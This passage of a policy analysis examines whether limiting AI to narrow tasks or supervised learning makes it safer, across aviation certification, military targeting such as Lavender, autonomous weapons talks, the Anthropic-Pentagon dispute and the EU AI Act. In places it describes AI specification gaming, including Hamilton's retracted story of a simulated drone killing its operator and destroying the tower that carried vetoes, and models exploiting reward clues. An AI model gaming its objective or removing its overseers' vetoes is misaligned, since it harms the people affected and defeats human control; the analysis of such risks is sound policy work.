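| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 |
| E | No effect on safety | No limit |

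The rates apply to the failure of a whole function. Nobody can measure a rate of one in a billion for mistakes in software design, so the level instead sets how thoroughly the developer must specify, review and test the software.

The level depends on how people use a model as well as on what it produces. For example, a network might find the runway in a camera image. If it only highlights the runway for a pilot who has other instruments to check, a mistake might count as major. If it lands the aircraft by itself, the same mistake could be catastrophic, and the draft could not be used to approve the network on its own.

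The committee excludes RL at every level, and it excludes supervised models from the functions where a failure would do the most harm. A narrow-task rule that allowed any classifier in medicine or defence would be more permissive than the committee's.

Run-time assurance may ease the limit on using learned components in the most critical functions. Existing aviation practice can allow one part of a function to have a lower assurance level if an independent part, built to the highest level, prevents the worst outcome. A learned component at level C could then contribute to a function whose failure would be catastrophic, if the monitor and backup around it met level A.

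### Why the committee left it out

The committee's main worry about machine learning is traceability. In conventional aircraft software, an engineer can link each piece of code to the requirement it serves and question any piece that serves none. In a neural network, people can't read the design directly, and none of the millions of numerical weights corresponds to a particular requirement.

This explains why aviation needs a new standard, but not why the standard excludes RL, since a supervised network is just as hard to trace. According to the presentation, the committee kept the scope narrow to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. It also argues that allowing only supervised offline learning reduces risk by preventing models from learning in service and limiting how developers can integrate them into a larger system.

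The argument about learning in service does not cover every RL system either. A developer could train a policy by RL in a simulator, freeze it and install it as fixed software. It would learn nothing in flight, but the draft would still exclude it. A better explanation for the exclusion is probably the kind of evidence available. The presentation treats safety in machine learning as performance against set thresholds. A developer can test a supervised runway detector on images with known answers and count the mistakes. An RL policy's actions affect which situations it meets next, so the developer has to test whole sequences, usually in a simulator, and then show that the simulator is accurate enough.

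The draft's stated reasons for excluding RL don't include specification gaming. The closest is a general aim to limit development errors and unintended behaviour, which would cover gaming but also a runway detector that fails in fog. The draft is therefore evidence that experts find RL harder to assure, not that excluding RL prevents gaming.

### What legal force does the scope have?

A technique outside a standard's scope is not necessarily banned. Aviation law requires a manufacturer to show an authority that its product is safe enough, and industry standards offer an agreed way to do so, called a means of compliance. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, the committee's earlier statement of concerns, gives providing such a means as the purpose of the committee's work. Authorities decide which standards to accept. ASTM's *WK97880* (2026), a draft from another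 standards body, refers to standards that the ASTM committee considers mature enough for aviation authorities to accept as means of compliance.

A manufacturer with an RL system may still propose its own evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) can respond with special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular project when it includes something new that the ordinary rules do not cover. EASA's roadmap for AI reports that the agency already applies its AI concept papers to certification projects in this way. The papers are otherwise non-binding guidance, but special conditions can make them binding for a specific aircraft.

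Although no law forbids RL in certified functions, being outside the standard may still keep it out. The manufacturer has to persuade the authority before it can sell the product, and without an accepted method it also has to negotiate what would count as proof, which adds cost and delay. A hospital or data centre that can install software without prior approval would not face the same pressure.

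### From supervised learning to RL

The standard is late. An older EUROCAE listing gave a target date of 31 December 2025. The August 2025 presentation, by which time an SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, gave a new date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* lists ED-324 as still under development. *WG-114*, the committee's work page on the EUROCAE site, lists it as a draft due by 31 December 2026, so the June date appears to have passed without publication.

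The committee already plans a second issue of the standard, which will cover more techniques, including RL. The work page also lists a separate report on RL, due by 30 June 2027, that will compare what RL would require with what the standard contains.

EASA is separately moving in the same direction. In November 2025 it published a rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in data without labels). EASA intends to add RL and generative AI later, and planned a second proposal for 2026 to build the framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

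The agency's concept papers are further ahead. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds RL and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. It also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may supervise remotely or be absent.

| Document | Learning methods | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ARP6983/ED-324, first issue | Supervised | Draft, due by 31 December 2026 |
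| ARP6983/ED-324, second issue | More methods, including RL | Planned |
| NPA 2025-07 | Supervised and unsupervised | Proposed in November 2025 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds RL and symbolic AI | Consultation ended in August 2026 |

EASA also grades AI systems by how much authority they have, separately from how developers trained them. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels. At level 0, AI only processes information and has no link to decisions. At level 1 it assists a person, at level 2 it can act automatically under a person's oversight, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people can trust a system too much or too little.

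Aviation can restrict how models are trained because approval comes before sale. To get a model approved, the manufacturer has to document how it was trained, so the authority does not have to infer the method from the model's behaviour. The restriction has not yet been tested as a safety measure, because the standard is still a draft and there are no accident or failure rates under it to compare. The draft covers only supervised learning because that was the easiest place to start, and it does not present this limit as permanent. Work on RL is already scheduled, even though the first issue of the standard has not come out.

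## Do narrow tasks make military AI safer?

Aviation authorities decide what evidence a system needs based on the harm its worst mistake would cause. A narrow-task rule is based on the system's outputs and training methods instead. The two approaches differ most in defence, where an army can use a system that outputs only a number to help decide whom to kill.

### A score for each person

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described a system called Lavender, which they said the Israeli military had used to choose people to bomb in Gaza. Their report, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. By the officers' account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. *‘Lavender’*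 reports that the system marked up to 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

The officers said the army began relying on these lists after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged about 90% correct. If that rate held for the whole list, up to 3,700 people were on it by mistake. According to the passage reprinted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male.

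The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said its analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts differ most on how much checking took place, and outsiders can't settle that without access to the system and its records.

If the officers are right, Lavender would have met almost every requirement of a narrow-task rule. Its output was a bounded score, it learned from labelled examples, and an officer approved each strike. It could still do harm without gaming its objective. One officer complained that the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training examples. This is the same kind of mistake as using healthcare costs as a proxy for illness, and a ban on RL would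 not have corrected it.

### How a score becomes a decision

A score has no effect until somebody chooses a threshold. The officers said their threshold changed depending on how broadly the army defined a militant. Suppose a system scores a million adults, of whom 30,000 are militants. A high threshold marks 80% of the militants and 0.25% of everyone else, while a lower one marks 90% and 2%.

| Threshold | Militants marked | Others marked | Share marked by mistake |
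|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24,000 | 2,425 | 9% |
| Lower | 27,000 | 19,400 | 42% |

Lowering the threshold adds 3,000 militants and almost 17,000 other people. The model is the same in both rows, but a sample checked at the high threshold would give a badly misleading error rate for the lower one. Ranking people has a similar weakness, because commanders who want 100 new targets a day can always take the top 100, however weak the evidence about those people.

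Human review should catch some of these errors, but a check of the target's sex catches very few because it passes every wrongly marked man. If one in ten marked people was marked by mistake, and a tenth of those are women, the check lowers the error rate from 10% to about 9.1%. One officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work, at 20 minutes each. An army in a hurry therefore has a strong reason to keep the check short.

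Commanders had also set the threshold and the permitted number of deaths in advance, so an officer with 20 seconds had little left to decide. According to the sources, as reported by the news site Nordot, the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level member, and staff treated the machine's output "as if it were a human decision". Such a system formally satisfies an authority restriction, but the restriction would mean more if the officer had to make the case from the underlying intelligence before seeing the score.

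### Reinforcement learning in the cockpit

The best-known military use of RL affected people less. In August 2020 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winner, an RL agent built by Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot five fights to none. The simulation allowed only guns. An aircraft did damage while its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of the attacker's nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away.

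Heron's agent often flew straight at its opponent and fired as the two aircraft approached each other. Air Force training rules forbid pilots to practise head-on gun attacks because the aircraft may collide, but the contest did not apply those rules to the programs. The agent also had exact information about the other aircraft's position, which no real sensor provides. Whether the head-on attacks were specification gaming depends on what the designers wanted. The agent won the contest it had trained for, and a pilot in a real war might take the same risk. But DARPA's larger aim was a program that pilots would trust to fly with them, and the score did not measure that trust.

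DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. AI agents first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 one fought a practice dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. The programme added several limits that the simulation had lacked:

- Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the agent off at any moment.
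- The agents had to follow safety rules for practice combat.
- The team began with defensive manoeuvres before trying offensive ones.
- The aircraft carried no live weapons.

DARPA said the safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights. It declined to say which side won, and it has not released enough data to show how often an agent came close to breaking a rule. The flights are therefore only modest evidence that such limits work, but they show that a team can put an RL policy in a dangerous machine while people can still switch it off.

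The X-62A would break a rule allowing only supervised learning, which Lavender, as the officers described it, would satisfy. The difference in harm came from what people allowed each system to affect and how easily they could stop it. That comparison would change if an air force put the X-62A's AI agent in an aircraft with live missiles and nobody on board to take over.

A widely repeated story about RL in combat describes a thought experiment that the US Air Force never simulated. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator when the operator vetoed some strikes. After it was trained not to do this, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the vetoes. Hamilton later explained that he had misspoken. The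 story illustrates how penalizing one exploit can lead a system to another, but it is not evidence that this has happened.

### What governments and the Red Cross want to limit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that a sensor triggers the strike when something matches a general "target profile", such as the heat or radar signature of a military vehicle. The user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where.

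Under this definition, a weapon can be autonomous and still perform a very narrow task. Landmines qualify, although they use no machine learning. A more sophisticated weapon may run software with only two outputs, match and no match. A rule that required bounded classifiers would still allow that weapon, because the rule limits only the classifier and the danger comes from connecting it to an explosive.

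The ICRC wants a treaty that limits where, when and against what people may use autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012) relies more on internal review and commanders' judgement than the ICRC's proposal does.

| | ICRC proposal | US directive, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | No people; only objects that are military by nature, such as warships | No type of target excluded |
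| Place and time | Limits on area, duration and scale; no civilians present | The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask |
| Human role | Supervision, with time to intervene and switch the weapon off | "Appropriate levels of human judgment"; senior officials review many systems before development and before use |
| Predictability | Ban on weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain | Realistic testing, repeated after changes |
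| Learning method | No general limit | No general limit |

The limits on place and time reduce the number of outcomes a commander must consider. The ICRC holds that a commander must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, which is possible only if those outcomes are few. Suppose a weapon searches for enemy radars and, for every 10,000 square kilometres it searches for an hour, encounters on average one civilian object that matches the target profile. If it is active for one hour over 10 square kilometres, it has a 0.1% chance of encountering at least one such object. If it is active for 24 hours over 1,000 square kilometres, the chance rises to about 91%, even though its classifier is equally accurate.

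There are good reasons for these proposals not to restrict training. The laws of war apply to attacks and their effects, and the ICRC describes these laws as "technology neutral". They also give people the duty to judge an attack, so it is natural to ask what those people knew and controlled. A training restriction would not cover mines and other simple weapons. It would also be hard to check, because armies keep their software secret and two weapons with different training can behave alike.

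The ICRC comes closest to restricting training when it says that weapons that keep learning after activation are likely to be unlawful, because they may apply force in ways the user did not foresee. It takes a similar view of complex swarms whose behaviour people can predict only as a set of probabilities. Aviation's draft standard also excludes learning in service. The ICRC would not exclude a policy merely because developers trained it with reinforcement learning. It could accept one that they froze before use and whose effects they could predict well enough, but it would reject an unpredictable network even if they had trained it with supervised learning.

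Lavender would escape most of these limits because the ICRC paper excludes software that helps people decide, and a system that only produces names does not apply force. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that governments should treat the whole chain of software as a weapon system, from combining sensor data to selecting targets and deciding when to strike. That would close part of the gap, but it could also bring much ordinary intelligence software under weapons rules, so governments would have to decide how directly an output must lead to a strike before the rules apply.

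The US directive is more permissive than its reputation suggests. When the department issued the 2023 version, the official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommended tightening the definitions in the update, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

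The Pentagon is preparing to use more autonomous systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a December 2026 memo set deadlines for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. The EU AI Act excludes military systems.

### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. An expert group, the GGE on LAWS, drafted possible elements of an agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This description again concerns what the weapon does, not how it learned. The group adopted its final report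 on 4 September 2026, its chair told a United Nations meeting.

The treaty's review conference in November was supposed to decide the next step. Halfway through the week, campaigners counted 98 countries in favour of binding rules (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording was weakened during the final night. The protocol first became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". By about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the draft called on countries to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate", which the conference replaced with "elaborate", and to "prohibitions and restrictions",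 which it deleted.

Countries have therefore agreed to keep working on a text, but they haven't agreed on what it should forbid or whether it will bind them. Any one of them can still block it. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to US and Russian opposition, and ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and those that blocked this one would have little reason to join.

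### A supplier's own limits

A company can restrict military use by contract even if governments do not. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the contract prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". These limits did not depend on how Anthropic had trained the model.

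In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

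Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance would threaten basic freedoms. The department held that the government, rather than a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Its lawyers also warned that a company with its own red lines might disable or alter its model during an operation. This concern is stronger for a model that the supplier can change remotely than for a fixed copy on the military's own computers.

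The demand for "any lawful use" was broader than it might appear. US policy calls for human judgement over the use of force, but Directive 3000.09 does not ban any particular weapon, and the department can rewrite it. Anthropic's contract would have ruled out some weapons that the directive allows.

The company challenged the decision in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding ample support for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a security risk.

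Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also objects that it had no proper notice or chance to respond. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. If the ruling stands, a supplier that insists on limits like these risks losing its military contract and its sales to other contractors for use in Pentagon work.

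## Can the restriction be written into law?

The EU AI Act contains an exemption that resembles a narrow-task rule. The Act imposes extensive duties on anyone who makes or uses a "high-risk" system, but Article 6(3) lifts most of those duties if the system performs only a "narrow procedural task". EU lawmakers did not count scoring or ranking people as narrow, although supporters of a narrow-task rule regard these tasks as the safe alternative to open-ended optimization.

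Article 6(1) classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices. Article 6(2) adds a fixed list of uses in eight areas, including critical infrastructure, employment, essential services such as credit, and law enforcement. Companies may still sell a high-risk system, but they must show that it works as intended and that they have assessed and reduced its risks.

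Only the listed uses can qualify for the exemption. A scan sorter probably can't, because software that helps doctors diagnose patients is usually a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The system trained to shorten hospital stays might avoid high-risk status if its maker sold it as bed-management software, because it might then be neither a medical device nor a listed use, unless a public hospital used it to decide who was eligible for care. The Act could then impose heavier duties on the sorter with three labels than on the system that shortens stays by whatever means it finds.

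### What counts as narrow

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, explains the exemption with examples. A system has to meet only one of four conditions to qualify.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Could be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Files visa documents into fixed folders, such as "identity documents" | Marks documents "useful" or "less useful", or scores or ranks them |
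| Improves the result of finished human work | Flags contradictions in a finished report | Proposes a substantially different solution |
| Detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Shows officials where completed eligibility checks differ from earlier ones | Proposes outcomes for live cases |
| Prepares for an assessment | Gives an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommends a decision in the case |

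The exempt systems don't normally affect the substance of a decision. If a system meets one of the conditions for exemption, nobody separately assesses whether it is dangerous. The Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many companies expect.

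The number of outputs does not affect whether a system passes the test. A system with two labels, "useful" and "less useful", fails, while one that files documents into 40 folders could pass. This is sensible, because a company could easily get round a limit on outputs. Nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish 512 cases, so a system limited to two outputs could choose among 300 classes by answering nine times. The US Food and Drug Administration now also gives more weight to how urgent a decision is than to how many options the software lists.

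A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or likely behaviour. Grouping people by recorded age or height does not necessarily count as profiling, but predicting who will repay a loan does. In an example from the European Commission, a customs system that assesses consignments by their route and payment method is not profiling because it evaluates goods. A tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions would lose the exemption if it also evaluated the recruiters' personal characteristics.

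Many rankers a bank or hospital would want are therefore ineligible, because they order people by predicted default or predicted need for care.

### Why the law treats rankings as a risk

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. Suppose an employer receives 200 applications, and a program ranks them so that a manager can read only the top 20. The ranking settles the outcome for the other 180 applicants, because nobody will read their applications, even though the program never rejects anyone.

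Supporters of a narrow-task rule consider a ranker safer than a system that can choose its own methods, because the ranker has fewer ways to reach a high score without doing what people want. EU lawmakers are in effect comparing the ranker with an official who reads every application, and they see an added risk. Both judgements are reasonable. The American model that ranked patients by predicted healthcare costs could not choose its own methods, yet it passed over many of the sickest Black patients.

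A law could reflect both judgements by allowing rankers but imposing duties on them, and by forbidding open-ended optimization. But a ban that exempted only what the AI Act calls a "narrow procedural task" would forbid most of the systems the proposal is meant to favour.

The Act does not favour one learning method over another. EU lawmakers came closest to regulating methods in July 2026, when the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A new annex has separate codes for systems based on "search and optimisation", systems that "learn from their environment" and "Agentic AI". The codes specify only which kinds of system an assessment body is qualified to examine. Lawmakers can therefore name something close to RL in a statute, but here they did not restrict its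 use.

In one respect, the Omnibus treats optimization as a reason for lighter regulation. A component has a safety function if it is meant to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. The European Parliament and Council explain that this excludes systems meant solely for "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency". A program that only saves energy in a cooling plant would therefore have no safety function, but it could still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

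### Four drafting problems

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider (usually the developer) states in manuals, advertising and technical documents. This test works well for a program sold to read X-rays, but less well for a language model that can write a poem or assess a loan application. The European Commission therefore looks at everything the provider publishes. If these materials present a model as suitable for almost anything, its intended purpose includes the high-risk uses. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service does not change this if the sales material encourages them.

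A provider can avoid this by consistently describing one limited use, which narrows the stated purpose but leaves the model as capable as before. The Act partly deals with this by shifting responsibility, so a hospital that gives a general-purpose model a new, high-risk purpose can acquire the legal duties of a provider. Those duties are the same whether or not the model's developers used RL.

A second problem is that a company can divide one system into several. Suppose it sells three recruitment modules: one extracts qualifications from CVs, one finds similar past employees, and one ranks the applicants. The first two might be exempt if sold alone. The European Commission would assess all three as one system if together they materially influence who gets the job, and it applies the same principle to AI agents that work through linked actions. A narrow-task rule would need this principle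 too. Otherwise, a supervised model that writes discharge plans and another that picks the plan with the shortest predicted stay would each comply.

The principle is hard to apply to ordinary supporting software. A component linked to a high-risk system can stay exempt only if it is separable and does not "structure or feed" outputs that materially influence a case. The Commission gives converting scanned visa forms into text as an example of a narrow procedural task. But if another program uses that text to judge whether an applicant is credible, the converter feeds that judgement. The draft, read literally, would then remove the converter's exemption even though its work hasn't changed.

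Companies might also try to escape the rules by adding a human reviewer. The Commission does not accept this, because human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and high-risk systems need human oversight anyway. A provider therefore can't exempt a credit-scoring system by adding an approval button. Human review does matter for systems that look for patterns in past decisions, where it must be "meaningful and comprehensive". The 20-second checks that Israeli officers described would presumably fail that standard. A two-minute minimum would be more precise, but staff could comply by leaving the file open without reading it.

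The last problem is that providers decide whether their own systems are exempt. Before selling an exempt system, the provider must record its purpose, why it would otherwise be high-risk, which condition it meets and why it does not profile people. The provider must also enter the system in an EU database, although the Omnibus reduced the information required. Providers have a strong incentive to decide that a system is exempt, because they then avoid the cost of high-risk compliance.

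The draft's section on circumvention, 2.7.4, relies on market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale. They can re-examine a provider's decision, order the provider to comply and require corrections. They can also penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules, though that motive may be harder to prove than the misclassification. Authorities can at least see in the database which systems providers have exempted. The database won't include a system whose provider decided that its use was never on the high-risk list, because that provider claims no exemption and so doesn't have to register the system as exempt.

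### A two-step delay

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus postponed those for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said they did this because standards and guidance were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

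The classification guidelines were late too. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that they were due on 2 February 2026 and that the delay helped speed the Omnibus through. More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, consultation was open until 23 July, with formal adoption to follow. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission aimed to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, but it doesn't appear to have done so by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

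If a system is already on the market before the Act's start date, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus, having one unit on the market by then is enough to qualify for this exemption. A company could therefore sell one copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and a thousand identical copies the next year without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data would count as a significant design change. If it doesn't, a system's behaviour could change every month without ending its exemption.

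### Six hard cases

Suppose a legislature wrote each kind of restriction in one sentence:

- **Output rule.** A system may produce only labels from a fixed list, or an ordering of the items it receives.
- **Training rule.** Developers may train a system only by supervised learning on a fixed set of examples.
- **Authority rule.** No output may take effect until a qualified person approves it.

The table shows how these rules apply to six systems. A rule "catches" a dangerous system if it forbids it, "wrongly catches" a useful and reasonably safe system if it forbids it, and "misses" a dangerous system if it allows it.

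| System | Output rule | Training rule | Authority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL system rewarded for short stays, which answers yes or no to discharging a patient; a doctor approves | Misses | Catches | Misses if the doctor approves by habit |
| Language model trained by RL on general tasks, which gives each referral letter one urgency label; a doctor approves | Rightly allows | Wrongly catches if the model tests well | Rightly allows |
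| Ranker retrained every night on staff clicks; staff choose what to open | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Insulin pump that calculates the best dose from fixed equations, without learning | Wrongly catches | Rightly allows | Wrongly catches |
| Supervised copy of the RL discharge system; a doctor approves | Misses | Misses | Misses if the doctor approves by habit |
| Supervised scan classifier whose "routine" label sends the patient home | Misses | Misses | Catches |

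The training rule stops the yes-or-no discharge system, but it would also stop the harmless sorter that earns a point each time it matches a radiologist's label. The rule could exempt RL that scores each answer against a label recorded beforehand. The rule would then depend on what the reward measures, which is closer to the source of the danger than the algorithm's name.

Judging the language model requires evidence that a legislature won't have when it writes the rule. The model might respond to clues in a referral letter about what earns reward, as models did in the multiple-choice experiments. A hospital could test for this by adding and removing these clues and checking whether the label changes, but the training rule would forbid the model even if it passed the test.

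None of the three rules covers the ranker, because each night's file is fixed, the training is supervised, and a person decides what to open. But people tend to click on whatever comes first. Suppose staff open the first item 30% of the time and the fifth item 5% of the time, whatever the items contain. The first item will then look six times as relevant as the fifth in the records, and a model trained on them will keep it near the top.

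A legislature could close this gap by forbidding developers to train a system on data that its own outputs have influenced, much as Bengio and colleagues propose. But after a year of use, the ranker may have influenced almost every record the hospital holds, so the rule would prevent the hospital from updating it. To keep updating the ranker, the hospital could show staff a small share of cases in random order and retrain only on those. The rule would then have to specify how large that share must be and which cases are too urgent to shuffle.

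The insulin pump searches for the best plan without having been trained. Every five minutes, it uses equations to predict the patient's glucose under many possible sequences of doses, gives the first dose of the best sequence and starts again. The training rule allows the pump only because it was not trained, so the rule would also allow a pump whose objective put saving insulin ahead of the patient's health. Cohen and colleagues' definition of planning agents does not depend on learning, but it covers only long-term planners, and this pump plans just a few hours ahead.

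The output rule forbids the pump because a dose can be any amount up to a maximum. Its maker could comply by rounding every dose to the nearest 0.05 units. If the maximum is one unit, the pump would then choose from 21 "labels" and behave almost exactly as before. The authority rule would require 288 approvals a day, many while the patient was asleep. Fixed limits on doses and an automatic cut-off at low glucose would protect the patient better than any of the three rules.

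A legislature would also have to decide whether the pump is AI. The Act's definition requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs, and the European Commission notes that this excludes some automated decision-making software. But the Omnibus has a code for AI systems based on search and optimisation, so a system that does not learn could still count as AI.

The supervised copy of the discharge system has learned the original's habits from recorded decisions. The training rule could forbid developers to use examples produced by a banned system. But if doctors had followed the RL system's advice for a year, their records would contain many of its decisions under their names, and a model that imitated those doctors would learn the same habits.

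Only the authority rule covers the classifier that sends patients home, because the danger comes from what the hospital does with the label. The rule would also cover a classifier that stops a power saw when it detects a hand. That classifier would be useless if it had to wait for approval, so the rule needs an exception for automatic actions that reduce danger. The exception would be easy to apply to a saw but harder to apply to a power grid, where cutting off one district may protect the others.

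### Precise rules and vague ones

The training rule is the most precise of the three, since a developer knows whether it used reinforcement learning. But harmful behaviour can also enter a system through retraining, imitation, selection among several versions, or a search by two compliant models. Amending the rule to cover each of these routes makes it depend more on what the system's outputs cause and less on how its developers trained it. Aviation's draft standard avoids much of this difficulty because it covers only supervised models and does not ban others.

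A rule about effects leaves fewer of these gaps. The EU tests whether a system materially influences a decision, and the result doesn't change if a company replaces an RL policy with a supervised copy, divides it into modules or rounds its outputs. Errors are also less serious than they would be under a ban, because a system that the Act wrongly treats as high-risk can still be sold once it meets the requirements.

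The disadvantage is that nobody can be sure in advance what "materially" means. The Commission's draft on the listed uses alone runs to nearly 150 pages, most of it explanation and examples, and a court could still disagree with it. Small companies will find this harder than large ones, which can pay lawyers to make the judgement. An authority restriction is vague in the same way, because it is easier for a law to require approval than to define a careful reviewer.

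A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by combining a rule about effects with a few precise prohibitions. For example, it could forbid hospitals from rewarding a discharge system for shorter stays, or from choosing between versions of it by length of stay, whatever learning method its developers used. This would cover both a system trained by reinforcement learning to shorten stays and the practice of keeping whichever version shortens stays most. The broader rule would still be necessary to cover proxies that nobody had thought to list.

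Such a list would need regular changes. The AI Act lets the Commission add to or modify the conditions in Article 6(3) without a new law, and a change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. The Commission could use this power to close a loophole quickly, but companies can also lobby the Commission to widen the exemption.

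## Can an inspector tell whether a system obeys the rule?

An inspector can check a restriction on outputs or authority by examining the software around a model. A training restriction is harder to check, because it concerns what a developer did months earlier on its own computers. It is harder still to find out whether a model has learned a goal that nobody gave it.

### Outputs and approvals

A hospital can enforce an output restriction with a short program, called a gate, between the model and everything else. The gate accepts "immediate", "today" or "routine", and sends the scan to a radiologist if the model produces anything else. For a ranker, the gate checks that the output list contains exactly the items that went in. An inspector can read the gate's code and feed it forbidden outputs to confirm that it blocks them, without knowing how the model works.

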